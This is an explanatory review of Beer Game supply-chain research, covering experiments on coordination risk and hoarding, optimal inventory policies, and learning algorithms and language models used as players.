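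The plan works only if all four players keep to it. It also partly explains why orders still grew more variable in 83% of neighbouring pairs even in the best condition. Upstream players start by ordering nothing for longer, so if a team followed the plan perfectly, the standard deviation of orders would be 0 at the retailer, 0.98 at the wholesaler, 1.34 at the distributor and 1.58 at the factory. By the usual measure that is a bullwhip effect at every link, even though the players are only using up stock they don't need.

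Steady orders can still lead to high costs, however. In Croson and Donohue's game, customers bought 13 cases during a ten-week slump. A retailer who ordered 4 cases a week through a slump like that would end up with 27 extra cases. Wu and Katok say comparing costs gives very similar results, but they publish only the standard deviations.

The questionnaires suggest why practice was not enough without talk. Of the 32 players who had run the whole chain but could not talk to each other, ten wrote that they had tried to keep their orders steady. One wholesaler wanted to stay within a case of the previous order so that the supplier could predict the next one. Players gave up such plans when a teammate sent a huge order or shipped nothing, and 12 of the 32 said that some communication would have helped. *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (Croson, Donohue and colleagues, 2012) calls this problem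 coordination risk: a result depends on several people's decisions, and none of them can be sure what rule the others follow. Talking reduces that risk but does not guarantee that a team will choose the best rule. In one team that had both practised and talked, a player proposed that everyone pass on the orders they received, and the other three refused.

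## Human teams told that demand would never change

Players who knew the range of customer demand, or could see everyone's stock, still amplified orders. But customers in those games might buy 8 cases one week and none the next, so players had some uncertainty to react to. In 2003, Croson and colleagues removed that uncertainty by telling 160 students at an American university that customers would buy exactly 4 cases every week. Most still failed to order 4 cases a week, and the all-human teams produced large swings.

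### A game with no reason to amplify

The players heard the demand figure before the game, saw it confirmed on their screens every week, and all correctly answered a quiz that included it. They then played 48 weeks under the standard costs and delays, with no time limit on decisions. Each stage began with no stock and no backlog, and 4 cases were on their way at every step. If all four players ordered 4 cases a week, each would receive 4, ship 4 and hold nothing, and the team's cost for the whole game would be zero.

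This set-up had none of the causes of amplification in the rational models. The standard game already has no ordering costs, price changes or competition for scarce beer, and constant, known demand removed the one remaining cause, forecasting. Constant demand also meant that players needed no safety stock against a surge in sales. The opening stock of zero was already the best level, so they did not have to work out how to reach a better one.

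### The baseline

Ten teams played with no further help, and none stayed close to 4 cases a week. Croson and colleagues excluded two of these teams as outliers because at least two members' orders varied far more than those of other players in the same position. In the other eight teams, factories ordered an average of 19 cases a week. The factories' largest weekly orders averaged 215 cases, and the highest was 500.

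The typical standard deviation of a player's orders was 15.7 cases (the average of the medians for the four positions), compared with zero for customer demand. In 79% of neighbouring pairs, the upstream player's orders varied more than the downstream player's (p = 0.0025).

The median team spent $9,151, while Sterman's teams, who did not know what customers would buy, averaged $2,028. The comparison is loose because Sterman's games were shorter and he excluded teams that kept poor records. His teams also started with 12 cases at each stage, which may have helped them more than knowing the demand would have.

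Croson and colleagues fitted Sterman's ordering rule to each player. The median player corrected 47% of a shortfall each week (α = 0.47) and gave a case on order 8% of the weight of a case in stock (β = 0.08). For 80% of players, β was significantly below 1, and for 60% it was not significantly different from zero. The median desired total of stock and supply line was 4.4 cases, but a stage with a four-week lead time needs 16.

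### Doubts about teammates

In questionnaires after the game, some players wrote that they knew ordering 4 cases every week would be cheapest but did not believe their teammates understood this or would do it. One retailer tried to hold 4 cases in stock "just in case something happened along the line". A factory player complained that teammates' orders "would jump from 6 to 200 and back to 4".

Croson and colleagues trace this coordination risk to two sources. First, the best rule may not be common knowledge, which requires every player to know it, know that the others know it, and so on. Second, players may not trust their teammates to follow a rule even when everyone knows it. This doubt is about teammates' ability rather than their motives, since the whole team shares one score.

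Economists usually study coordination in games with several equilibria, which are outcomes where no player would gain by being the only one to switch. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. If both hunt the stag, neither wants to switch, and the same is true if both hunt hares. Hunters who don't trust each other may settle for hares, even though both would do better hunting the stag.

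The constant-demand Beer Game has only one equilibrium, in which everyone orders 4 cases. A single extra order can knock the chain out of this equilibrium, and the delays can keep it from returning. A mistaken order stays in the supply chain for weeks, whereas the hunters in a stag hunt can start afresh the next day.

### Announcing the best rule

If players over-order because they don't know what rule their teammates follow, publicly announcing the best rule should help. Croson and colleagues told ten new teams that the team's cost would be lowest if each player ordered enough to bring stock plus outstanding orders up to 16 cases, or 12 at the factory. Players were free to ignore this advice.

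The typical standard deviation fell from 15.7 to 5.4 (p = 0.012). The median cost also fell, to $3,396, but this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Orders still grew more variable in 83% of neighbouring pairs (p = 0.0001). Although players were told in the announcement to count beer on order, the median β was 0.10, almost the same as in the baseline (p = 0.63).

The announcement taught each player the rule and also let them know that their teammates had learned it, so the improvement does not show that common knowledge helped. Giving each player the rule in a private note would have separated the two effects, but Croson and colleagues had no such condition. The announcement also did not mention backlog, so a player who took it literally would never have ordered the beer needed to clear one.

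In an early set of slides, *Behavioral Causes of the "Bullwhip" Effect in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues concluded that telling players the best policy "does not help them". They had five teams in each all-human condition. In the published article, with twice as many teams, they concluded that it does help.

### Three programmed partners

An announcement can't guarantee that teammates will follow the rule. Croson and colleagues therefore gave each of 40 people three computer partners programmed to follow it, with ten people playing each position. The participants heard the same announcement and knew that their partners were programmed.

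A chain with three perfect players is bound to do better than a human team, so it is more useful to compare individuals. Croson and colleagues compared the human player in each of these chains with the retailers in the human teams, who also received an order for exactly 4 cases every week. After they removed outliers, 35 players remained.

| | Retailers, baseline | Retailers, rule announced | Players with programmed partners |
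|---|---|---|---|
| Median standard deviation of orders | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Median cost | $336 | $122 | $47 |

The players with programmed partners had steadier orders than the baseline retailers (p = 0.012). Compared with the retailers who had heard the rule, the difference in orders could easily be chance (p = 0.43), and the difference in cost was significant only at the 10% level. The evidence that trust adds anything to an announcement is therefore weak. (The share of neighbouring pairs with amplification has little meaning here, because each chain has only one human.)

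Nine of the 40 participants ordered 4 cases every week. Among the others, the median β was 0.14, which was not significantly higher than in the baseline (p = 0.27). Of their β estimates, 96% were significantly below 1.

The comparison with baseline retailers probably overstates the effect of trust. Those retailers received steady orders, but mistakes by the players above them could delay their deliveries, so they were reacting to actual shortages as well as to the fear of them.

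### Twelve cases to spare

Real companies can rarely control how their suppliers behave, so Croson and colleagues looked for a remedy that would work while partners remained unpredictable. They gave ten more teams 12 cases of stock at each stage. These teams knew that demand was constant but were not told the best ordering rule.

The typical standard deviation was 3.8, compared with 15.7 in the baseline (p = 0.001), and the median cost was $1,890 (p = 0.0065). If every player had ordered exactly the amount ordered from them, the team would have kept its 12 cases at each stage throughout and paid $1,152. The median β was 0.24, higher than in any other condition but not significantly above the baseline (p = 0.14).

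Croson and colleagues report that orders became more variable in 62% of neighbouring pairs (p = 0.097). Removing three outliers left seven teams, so this is 13 of 21 pairs, for which an exact one-sided sign test gives p ≈ 0.19. The extra stock may have stopped amplification in the typical team, or the sample may be too small to detect it.

Croson and colleagues call this kind of buffer "coordination stock." Ordinary safety stock protects a firm against surprises from outside the chain, such as a jump in sales or a late ship, while coordination stock protects it against its partners' decisions. It doesn't make those decisions easier to predict, but it reduces the harm from bad ones.

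Suppose the retailer orders one extra case in a chain with no spare stock, and the other three players pass on the orders they receive. No one has the case, so the order goes all the way to the factory, which brews the case and sends it back through every stage. The retailer waits 15 weeks for it instead of four. The missing case spends 11 weeks in the wholesaler's backlog, seven in the distributor's and three in the factory's, which costs the team $21. If every stage has 12 cases in stock, the wholesaler ships the extra case immediately, and no one has a backlog.

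The longer wait also makes the swings harder to stop. According to the single-stage equation for Sterman's rule, a player with the median values from the teams with extra stock (α = 0.26 and β = 0.24) will have orders that settle down if beer always takes four weeks to arrive, but not if it always takes 15. Habits that are harmless in a chain with spare stock can therefore do serious harm in one without it.

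Extra stock also satisfies players who want a reserve. In the baseline, a player could build one only by ordering more than 4 cases, which pushed the supplier into backlog. Players with a reserve may also stay calmer. Croson and colleagues compare them to drivers who leave a wide gap, so they can ease off the accelerator when the car ahead slows, where a driver following closely would have to brake hard. Consistent with this, the median α was lower with extra stock than without it (0.26 against 0.47), though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

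The buffer saved more than it cost partly because a case of backlog cost twice as much as a case in stock. Croson and colleagues note that a buffer might not be worth holding for perishable or custom-made goods. The buffer's success is weak evidence for coordination risk in particular, because spare stock would help just as much if players had over-ordered for some other reason, such as doubting that demand would stay at 4.

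### How much coordination risk explains

The table shows the results for the three conditions with all-human teams, without outliers:

| | Baseline | Rule announced | Extra stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Typical standard deviation of orders | 15.7 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Median team cost | $9,151 | $3,396 | $1,890 |
| Pairs with amplification | 79% | 83% | 62% |
| Median α | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
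| Median β | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Coordination risk does not seem to be what makes players underweight the supply line. Players with programmed partners did not have to guess what their teammates would do, which should have left them more attention for beer on order. Yet their median β, the weight they gave to beer on order relative to inventory, was only 0.14.

Distrust of teammates does not seem to explain why players leave a working equilibrium, because they left it almost as often when their partners were programmed. Croson and colleagues counted the players who ordered something other than 4 cases before their incoming orders, deliveries or stock had changed. In the baseline, 72% did so, most of them in the first week, and they ordered an average of 2.6 cases too many. With the rule announced, the share was 75% and the average excess was 6.3 cases. With programmed partners, the share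 was 69% and the average excess was 3.9 cases.

Croson and colleagues suggest that the game may trigger an unconscious fear of other people's mistakes, even in players who know that their partners are machines. That would preserve the explanation but make it very hard to test, because removing the risk would no longer be expected to remove the behavior.

The third possibility is that players react less strongly to a shortage when they trust their partners to deal with it sensibly. The estimates of α are consistent with this. The median was 0.28 with the rule announced (p = 0.12 against the baseline) and 0.24 with programmed partners (p = 0.067). When Croson and colleagues simulated a team with the baseline medians, lowering α from 0.47 to 0.28 cut its cost from $1,650 to $1,332, or 19%. The real teams' median cost fell by 63%, so a lower α can account for only part of the improvement, at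 least in this simulation. A team of four median players also leaves out the few extreme players who may cause most of the excess cost in real teams.

Players who gave less weight to beer on order did not reliably correct shortages more gently, as they should have to make up for neglecting the supply line. The correlation between the estimates of that weight and of α, which measures how strongly a player corrects shortages, was weak and not significant, both with extra stock (r = 0.25, p = 0.21) and across the other three conditions (r = 0.16, p = 0.12).

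Comparing individuals gives a rough upper limit on how much coordination risk explains. Players with programmed partners had a median standard deviation 56% lower than the baseline retailers and a median cost 86% lower. Some of that difference came from learning the rule and some from reliable deliveries, so the share due to uncertainty about partners must be smaller. The rest of the problem is individual error, since 31 of 40 people failed to order 4 cases every week even with demand fixed, the best rule explained and every partner playing perfectly.

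Theory still supports a role for coordination risk. Croson and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Su that uncertainty about partners can produce a bullwhip effect among imperfectly rational players even when orders are filled immediately and there is no supply line to neglect.

### Hoarding when nothing is scarce

In the most extreme baseline team, the retailer never ordered more than 36 cases in a week, but the wholesaler's orders reached 30,000 and the distributor's 20,000. Sterman's rule, which uses fixed targets, explains less than 5% of the variation in these two players' orders.

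In *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, Sterman and Dogan (2015) looked for an explanation in what players do when deliveries slow down. Some people respond to a shortage by hoarding (building up a larger stock than usual) or by placing phantom orders (asking for more than they need to meet demand). Sterman and Dogan found clear signs of both in 20% of participants. In *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper*, Sterman adds that 22% placed orders more than 25 times customer demand, or more than 100 cases in a single week.

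The explanation depends on players raising their target for beer on order when they expect a longer wait. A player who expects to wait four weeks for beer and needs 4 cases a week wants 16 cases on order. If the supplier runs out and the wait seems to have grown to 15 weeks, the same calculation gives 60, so the player orders another 44. The supplier falls further behind, the wait grows again, and the player's target rises with it.

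In an earlier paper, *When Less Leads to More*, Dogan and Sterman tested a rule of this kind on 240 players. It fitted no better than Sterman's rule overall, but for 11 retailers, wholesalers and distributors whom the original rule described badly, it raised the average share of variance explained from 24% to 56%. Holding these players' expected wait at four weeks made the fit significantly worse, so they seem to have been reacting to slow deliveries. The evidence was weaker for factories, which always receive their beer after three weeks. These tests somewhat overstate the new rule's advantage, because Dogan and Sterman selected the players whose fit it improved most.

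The hoarding studies are not independent of the coordination experiment. In the 2014 conference version of *I'm not hoarding*, Sterman and Dogan describe their work as an extension of that experiment. The earlier paper has 240 players, which matches a full design of six conditions with 40 people each. Those conditions are the four above and two more from the early slides. In those two, players had 12 cases in stock and either heard the best rule or had programmed partners. Dogan and Sterman's most extreme team is also numbered 4 and started with no stock, like the most extreme team in the baseline. The 20% figure therefore very probably comes from a closer look at largely the same players, and does not count as a replication.

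Sterman and Dogan say that hoarding is never rational in this game, because no one competes for beer and every order eventually arrives. That is true for the team, but a single player who sees deliveries slow down and expects them to stay slow has some reason to keep more on order. Even a 15-week wait justifies only 44 extra cases in total, though, so it can't justify a player ordering thousands. Sterman and Dogan suspect that stress triggers an ancient urge to hoard that once helped people survive scarcity. This is speculation, because the estimates come from order records, which don't measure stress.

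The extreme teams also affect which remedy looks better. The median team with extra stock did at least as well as the median team that heard the rule. But three of the ten teams with extra stock were outliers, compared with none of the ten that heard the rule. With outliers included, the average cost was $202,646 in the baseline, $14,101 with extra stock and $4,562 with the rule announced. The difference of three outliers could be due to chance (one-sided p of about 0.11). If it is real, announcing a common rule protects a supply chain against panic better than extra stock does.

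## The best possible policy, and learning algorithms that search for it

The best policy is obvious when customers buy exactly 4 cases every week, but no one has proved what it is for the standard classroom game when their purchases vary. Inventory theorists have found the best policy for supply chains with somewhat different rules. Computer scientists have mostly used algorithms that search for good policies by playing the game thousands of times, rather than trying to prove which policy is best.

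### One planner for the whole chain

The basic theorem comes from Clark and Scarf (1960), in *Optimal Policies for a Multi-Echelon Inventory Problem*. Their chain has a single planner who sees all the stock and decides every order. Van Houtum (2006), in *Multiechelon Production/Inventory Systems*, sets out the other assumptions:

- Customer demand in each period is an independent draw from the same distribution, which the planner knows.
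- Goods take a fixed time to arrive once the supplier has them, and the supplier at the top of the chain never runs out.
- Stock costs money at every stage, but backlog costs money only when customers are the ones waiting.
- The chain runs forever, and the planner minimizes the average cost per period.

Clark and Scarf's method depends on counting stock in an unusual way. A stage's echelon stock is everything it holds plus everything downstream of it, including goods in transit, minus what the chain owes customers. In a chain of two stages, let x₁ be the retailer's echelon stock and x₂ the wholesaler's. The cost of one period is then

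h₂x₂ + h₁x₁ + (p + h₁ + h₂) × (customer backlog)

Here h₂ is the cost of holding a case at the wholesaler or in transit, h₁ is the extra cost of holding it at the retailer, and p is the cost of making a customer wait for it. (The last term includes h₁ and h₂ because x₁ and x₂ both subtract the backlog, which would otherwise reduce the storage bill.)

The first term depends only on x₂ and the rest depends only on x₁, so the planner can solve the problem one stage at a time. The planner first finds the best target for the retailer as if the wholesaler never ran out, then finds the best target for the two stages together, including the cost to the retailer of a shortage at the wholesaler. Each additional stage adds one step, and each step is a search for a single number. The resulting policy is an order-up-to rule, with a fixed target for each stage's echelon stock plus the goods on their way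 to that stage.

### Separate managers with separate bills

A wholesaler in the Beer Game can't see the retailer's stock, so it can't calculate its own echelon stock. Fangruo Chen's *Decentralized Supply Chains Subject to Information Delays* (1999) derives the best policy for a firm whose divisions have separate managers who all want to minimize total cost. Each manager sees only their own division's stock, and orders take time to reach them.

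In *The Stationary Beer Game*, Chen and Samroengraja (1998) turned this theory into a classroom exercise. Customer demand is normally distributed, with a mean of 50 kegs and a standard deviation of 20, and every player knows this. Under the best policy, each player applies the ordinary order-up-to rule to its own stock and supply line, with targets of 280 kegs for the retailer, 225 for the wholesaler, 214 for the distributor and 153 for the factory. If the retailer always orders up to 280 and the wholesaler up to 225, their combined total after ordering is always 505. The wholesaler therefore helps keep the combined total on target without seeing the retailer's stock, as long as the retailer sticks to its own target.

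With these targets, the chain costs $125 per period in the long run. If orders reached suppliers immediately, the lowest possible cost would be $51. Slow orders therefore account for more than half of the cost of perfect play, and the players cannot remove that part through trust or skill.

Chen also showed how a firm can reach the same optimum when it judges each manager on a separate bill. Billing managers for their own division's costs would fail because only the retailer pays for backlog in this game, so the other three would save money by holding no stock. Chen instead bills each manager for "accounting" inventory, the stock or backlog the division would have if its supplier always shipped on time. The firm sets the charges so that the target that minimizes a manager's bill is also the best target for the chain.

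| Per keg per period | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cost of stock | $1.00 | $0.75 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Actual cost of backlog | $10.00 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Accounting charge for stock | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Accounting charge for backlog | $10.70 | $0.70 | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| Target with the lowest accounting bill | 280 | 225 | 212 | 154 |
| Best target for the chain | 280 | 225 | 214 | 153 |

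A standard formula gives the targets with the lowest bills. Each target should cover demand during the lead time with a probability equal to the backlog charge divided by the sum of the two charges. For the retailer this is 10.70 ÷ 10.95, or 97.7%, which corresponds to two standard deviations above the mean. Demand over the retailer's four-period lead time has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 40, so the target is 280. The small differences in the last two columns are probably there because Chen and Samroengraja rounded the charges.

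Accounting costs remove part of the coordination risk. The retailer's costs depend only on its own orders and customer demand, so it has no reason to order extra in case the wholesaler runs out. Each stage further up the chain has costs that also depend on the orders of the stages below it. Managers therefore still have to trust the stages below them, but no longer have to worry about the stages above. The scheme doesn't help a manager who forgets the supply line, and it needs an owner who knows the demand distribution and every division's costs.

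Chen and Samroengraja designed a version of the game with accounting costs but reported results only for the team version, in which players share one score. Costs varied greatly among the 55 student teams, and orders again became more variable upstream. One team spent $182 per period, less than the $196 that the best targets would have cost over the same 30 periods. A team can beat those targets in a short game because they minimize the long-run average cost, and the cost of a short game also depends on the opening stock.

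In class, students also discussed having every stage order 50 kegs each period. Chen and Samroengraja call this a terrible strategy in the long run, because fixed orders never correct a surplus or a backlog.

### Why the classroom game has no proven optimum

The standard game breaks several of these assumptions. Customer demand changes once, and the players don't know when or by how much. A policy can be best only relative to some belief about demand, and the rules don't specify one. The game also ends after about 36 weeks, so the opening stock matters much more than in a chain that runs forever.

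The best policy is also harder to find when every stage pays for backlog, even if demand is random with a known distribution, as in Croson and Donohue's experiments. Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, knew of no algorithm that finds the best targets for such a chain. They add that once some players stop following a sensible rule, no one knows the best policy for the others.

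The Beer Game belongs to a class of problems in which several agents share a goal and each sees only part of the situation. Finding the best joint policy for such problems is NEXP-complete, so the time an exact method needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A general exact method is therefore unlikely to be practical. Learning algorithms give up the guarantee of an optimal policy to get an answer in reasonable time.

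### Evolving a rule

*Computers Play the Beer Game* (Kimbrough, Wu and Zhong, 2002) used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions by selection, recombination and random change. Each player's rule had the form "if the order received is x, order x + n". Six binary digits encoded n, one for the sign and five for the size, so 101001 meant x + 9. A team's four rules together made a 24-digit string, which had about 17 million possible values.

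The algorithm started with random strings and played a 35-week game with each one. It scored each string by the team's total cost and was more likely to copy strings with lower costs into the next generation. It then swapped sections between pairs of copies, flipped a few digits at random and repeated the process.

With the standard demand of 4 and then 8 cases, all four players converged on n = 0, which means passing on the order received. A team of four reached this rule by the 4th generation, a team of six by the 21st, and a team of eight by about the 80th, with a population of 2,000. Kimbrough and colleagues compared the four-player team with three groups of MBA students and three of undergraduates, and it had much lower costs than the students. (The undergraduates tended to do better than the MBAs.)

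The comparison favored the algorithm, which replayed the same game many times and kept what worked, while the students played only once. The rule it found is also less impressive in the standard game, where a team whose players order exactly what was last ordered from them pays almost four times Sterman's benchmark, because a rule that considers only the last order can't clear the backlogs that build up when demand rises.

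When demand varied randomly between 0 and 15 cases a week, the algorithm found rules that did better than passing orders on unchanged, such as every player ordering x + 1. When lead times also varied randomly, between 0 and 4 weeks, the third player in the best team ordered x + 2 and the others ordered x + 1. That team's costs were 2,555, compared with 7,463 for a team that passed orders on unchanged.

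These rules can't work well for long. In the last example, the factory brews 5 cases a week more than customers buy, so stock would eventually grow without limit. Kimbrough and colleagues explain that the rules work because the opening stock is too low and the game ends before the surplus becomes expensive. Even in a 100-week game, two of the four players used x + 1.

Kimbrough and colleagues also report that the bullwhip effect disappeared in every test. The format of the rules guarantees this, because adding a constant to every order leaves the variance unchanged and replacing negative orders with zero can only reduce it. The algorithm could not have found a rule that amplified the variance, so the result does not show whether a learner with more freedom would avoid doing so.

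### A network that learns what an order will cost

A better player would take its stock and supply line into account. Reinforcement learning offers a way to find such a policy. The algorithm tries different actions, observes what each one costs, and gradually comes to prefer the cheaper ones. In the version called Q-learning, it keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future cost of each action in each situation. After every move it adjusts the estimate towards

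cost this week + lowest Q in the new situation

Early versions stored these estimates in a table, which had to stay small. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues describe one from 2008 that sorted the stock position of each of the four stages into nine bands, giving 6,561 situations. It lost detail, and it required every player to know everyone's stock. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that can estimate costs for situations it has never met. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues built one that sees only what a Beer Game player would see:

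1. State. The network receives five numbers for each of the last five or ten weeks: the player's stock, backlog, goods on order, incoming order and arriving shipment. It needs this history because an order affects costs only weeks later.
2. Action. The network chooses how much to add to or subtract from the order just received. In the standard game, the choice runs from −8 to +8. It estimates the future cost of each option, and the player takes the cheapest.
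3. Exploration. At first the player chooses at random 90% of the time, which falls to 10% as training goes on. Otherwise it might never discover that an unfamiliar order is better.
4. Cost. Each week the algorithm records the player's own cost for stock and backlog. It stores up to a million such experiences and trains the network on random samples of them.
5. Feedback. After each game, the algorithm goes back and changes the recorded costs to reflect how the whole team did.

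The last step makes the network a team player. Without it, a wholesaler that pays for stock but not for backlog would learn to order nothing, whatever happened to the retailer. The algorithm replaces each week's recorded cost with

own cost this week + (w ÷ 3) × (team's average weekly cost − own average weekly cost)

The last bracket is the three partners' weekly cost, and w sets its weight. If the team's cost averages 20 a week and the player's own cost is 5, the partners average 5 each, and with w = 10 the algorithm adds 50 to the player's cost for every week of that game. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues tried values of w from 5 to 200 and found no general rule for choosing it. When w was too small, the player considered only its own costs, and when w was too large, the player neglected them.

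Every week of a game receives the same addition, so the feedback doesn't show which order caused the harm. The network has to learn this by comparing many games, and it trained on up to 60,000. Unlike Clark and Scarf's planner, the method doesn't require the demand distribution in advance, but it does require a very large sample.

### Good partners and bad ones

In all the tests, a single network played with three partners that followed fixed formulas. In the simplest game, customers bought 0, 1 or 2 cases a week and only the retailer paid for backlog, so Clark and Scarf's theory supplied the best targets. When the partners used those targets, the network's team had costs that were on average 2.3% higher than those of a team in which all four players used them.

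The network was most useful when its partners ordered by Sterman's rule. A team of four players using that rule incurred costs of 45.13 per week. The table shows the results of replacing one of them with either an order-up-to player or the network.

| Position replaced | Team cost with order-up-to player | Team cost with network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 36.52 | 35.14 | −4% |
| Wholesaler | 33.27 | 25.72 | −23% |
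| Distributor | 33.04 | 18.25 | −45% |
| Factory | 31.52 | 6.64 | −79% |

The costs of the individual stages suggest how the network did this. When it played the distributor, the wholesaler's cost fell from 9.84 to 0.11. In this game a wholesaler pays 2 for each case in stock and nothing for backlog, so its average stock must have fallen from about 5 cases to almost none. The network seems to have helped partners who hoarded beer by withholding it from them. This works only on stages below the network's own, which explains why the factory had the most to gain. The tactic would be much less attractive in the standard game, where every stage pays for backlog.

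Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues therefore also tested harder games, including the standard one. The next table compares the team's cost when the network plays one position with its cost when an order-up-to player plays that position, averaged over the four positions.

| Customer demand | Partners order up to set targets | Partners follow Sterman's rule | Partners order at random |
|---|---|---|---|
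| Random, 0 to 8 cases | +13% | −24% | +6% |
| Random, around 10 cases | +6% | −21% | −23% |
| 4 cases, then 8 | +42% | −60% | −7% |

The 42% difference is small in absolute terms, because the average costs were only 0.49 and 0.34. In that game the order-up-to players used the targets from Sterman's benchmark, which rely on hindsight. The network also benefited from hindsight, because it was trained on games with the same jump in demand.

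The savings with Sterman-rule partners are harder to interpret because the order-up-to player kept the targets meant for good partners. Edali and Yasarcan had already shown that such a player can do badly when its partners order poorly. A fairer comparison would be with a simple rule tuned to the same partners.

Paine compared the tuned version of Sterman's rule with a deep Q-network, each playing with partners modelled on Sterman's real teams. The tuned rule reduced the team's cost more in the retailer's position (46% against 34%) and the distributor's (57% against 40%), while the network reduced it more in the wholesaler's (46% against 25%). In the factory's position, the tuned rule reduced the cost by 35%, and the network raised it by 30%.

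The network did better than the tuned rule when the partners' orders also varied at random. With a standard deviation of 5 cases in those orders, the network cut costs by 56% at the wholesaler, compared with 6% for the rule, and it did slightly better at the retailer and the distributor. But it still raised costs at the factory. Much of the advantage that Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues found may therefore come from simply adapting to bad partners, which a formula with four numbers can also do.

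### Reusing a trained network

A network trained for one position and one set of costs may not suit another. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues trained 140 networks to find good settings for their simplest game, using about 329 days of processor time. To avoid repeating this for each new position or game, they used transfer learning, in which they copied a trained network, froze its first layers and retrained the rest.

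This took about 19 days of processor time, 17.6 times less than before. Most of the reduction came from skipping the search for good settings, which left only 12 networks to train. Each network also took about a third less time.

The transferred networks played somewhat worse than networks trained from scratch. In the same game but at a different position, their costs were 6.1% higher than with the best targets, compared with 2.3% for the originals. With new costs, a wider choice of orders and a different demand distribution, the gap was 17.4%, compared with 4.8% after full training. When the partners in that last game followed Sterman's rule, a transferred network's costs were still 38% lower than an order-up-to player's.

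The later journal version of *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* reports similar results on real-world data, and finds that a trained network still performs well when the costs of stock and backlog change. The team also built its player into an online Beer Game, where more than 4,000 people have played over 17,000 games.

### Several learners at once

Training all four players together is harder, because each one's partners keep changing as they learn. An order that worked well earlier in training may fail later only because the wholesaler now behaves differently. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues left this problem for later work. Recent studies mostly use variants of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which raises the probability of successful actions in small steps so that no player's behavior changes too abruptly.

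Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Echelon Inventory Management*, applied a variant that updates the players one after another, with each update accounting for the changes already made to the other players. The players share information during training but not afterwards. Kotecha and del Rio Chanona (2024), in *Leveraging Graph Neural Networks and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control*, summarize the results for a serial chain, reporting that the method did better overall than single-agent learning and that sharing information reduced the bullwhip effect.

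In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in the Beer Game itself, with demand between 0 and 8 cases. They trained one set of players independently and another with a shared "critic", a network that takes the state of the whole chain as input and estimates how well each player's situation will turn out. Both sets amplified orders significantly (p < 0.001), while a simple rule that adjusts its target to recent demand did not (p = 0.37).

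The most likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues rewarded each player for its own stage's profit. A wholesaler earns money on whatever the retailer buys, so an excessive order from the retailer can increase the wholesaler's profit. The wholesaler can learn from the critic how the state of the whole chain affects its own profit, but it has no incentive to improve anyone else's. The players in this study therefore shared information during training but not a goal, whereas the deep Q-network shared in the team's costs but observed only its own stock.

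### What joint training takes for granted

A shared goal requires someone to add up everyone's costs. The genetic algorithm needed the team's total to score a rule, and the deep Q-network needed it after every game. The total is easy to calculate in the Beer Game because the rules fix the same charges for everyone and a simulator records all the stock.

Separate companies have good reason to keep such figures from their suppliers and customers, who could use them in price negotiations. In *An Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Inventory Control Systems*, Mousa, van de Berg and colleagues (2023) object that most solutions to the inventory problem assume centralized information, which real supply chains of independent firms can't provide. Training with shared data and then playing with local data only partly answers this objection. The firms no longer need to exchange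 figures every week, but they still have to reveal them, or let a trusted party use them, before the first order.

A company could instead train its player in a simulator that uses estimates of its partners' costs. Since the deep Q-network tolerated changes in those costs, rough estimates might be enough. Estimating how the partners will order is probably harder. Players trained together adapt to one another, so a retailer's policy that works well with three trained partners may work badly with a wholesaler who panics.

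## Language models as players

The deep Q-network needed up to 60,000 practice games before it could play well. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can play from written instructions alone because it has already learned from a huge amount of text. Researchers can therefore put one at each of the four stages, as they would with students, and see how the supply chain performs. The better models have run up much lower costs in the game than the average student team, but the same model can play the same game well in one run and badly in the next.

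### Four copies of one model

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues replaced all four players with copies of a single language model in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026). They call this version the GenAI Beer Game. Each week, every copy receives a prompt with its stage's stock, backlog, incoming order, last order and last delivery, plus the costs and delays, and replies with a single number, the quantity to order. The copies can't send each other messages. Costs and customer demand are the same as in the standard game.

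The prompt names the Beer Distribution Game, so a model may draw on what it has read about the game. Its instruction to minimize "your total supply chain costs" could refer to the costs of one stage or of the whole team.

The human baseline comes from more than 100 Georgia Tech students in 12 groups. The researchers dropped one group that had spent $208,920, and the other eleven had an average cost of $3,207 over 20 weeks. The median was $1,735, so a few bad games raised the average a lot. Six groups had usable results for 25 weeks. Long and colleagues print their average cost as $6,739, but the six costs they list average $6,239.

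The researchers used the 20-week game to compare ways of setting up the models and the 25-week game to study reliability, with 30 runs of each set-up.

### What each lever did

Long and colleagues varied four things: the model, a cap on spending, the information that players received, and the wording of the goal. These are the average team costs over 20 weeks:

| | No help | Budget cap | Current demand shared | Cap and demand | Goal reworded |
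|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | $4,351 | $4,383 | – | $3,956 |
| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | $1,608 | $1,765 | $1,596 | $2,620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $2,080 | $1,235 | $1,559 | $1,063 | $1,758 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | $708 | $678 | $652 | $1,236 |

The choice of model made by far the largest difference. Llama 3.3 70B, the worst model in the full results, incurred costs of $11,743, sixteen times those of Qwen-3 4B. Some models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Microsoft's Phi-4, couldn't play because they broke the rules for placing an order in more than a quarter of cases. *The GenAI Beer Distribution Game Simulator*, a public version of the game, runs on GPT-4o mini, so it demonstrates the bullwhip effect well but is a poor guide to what language models can do.

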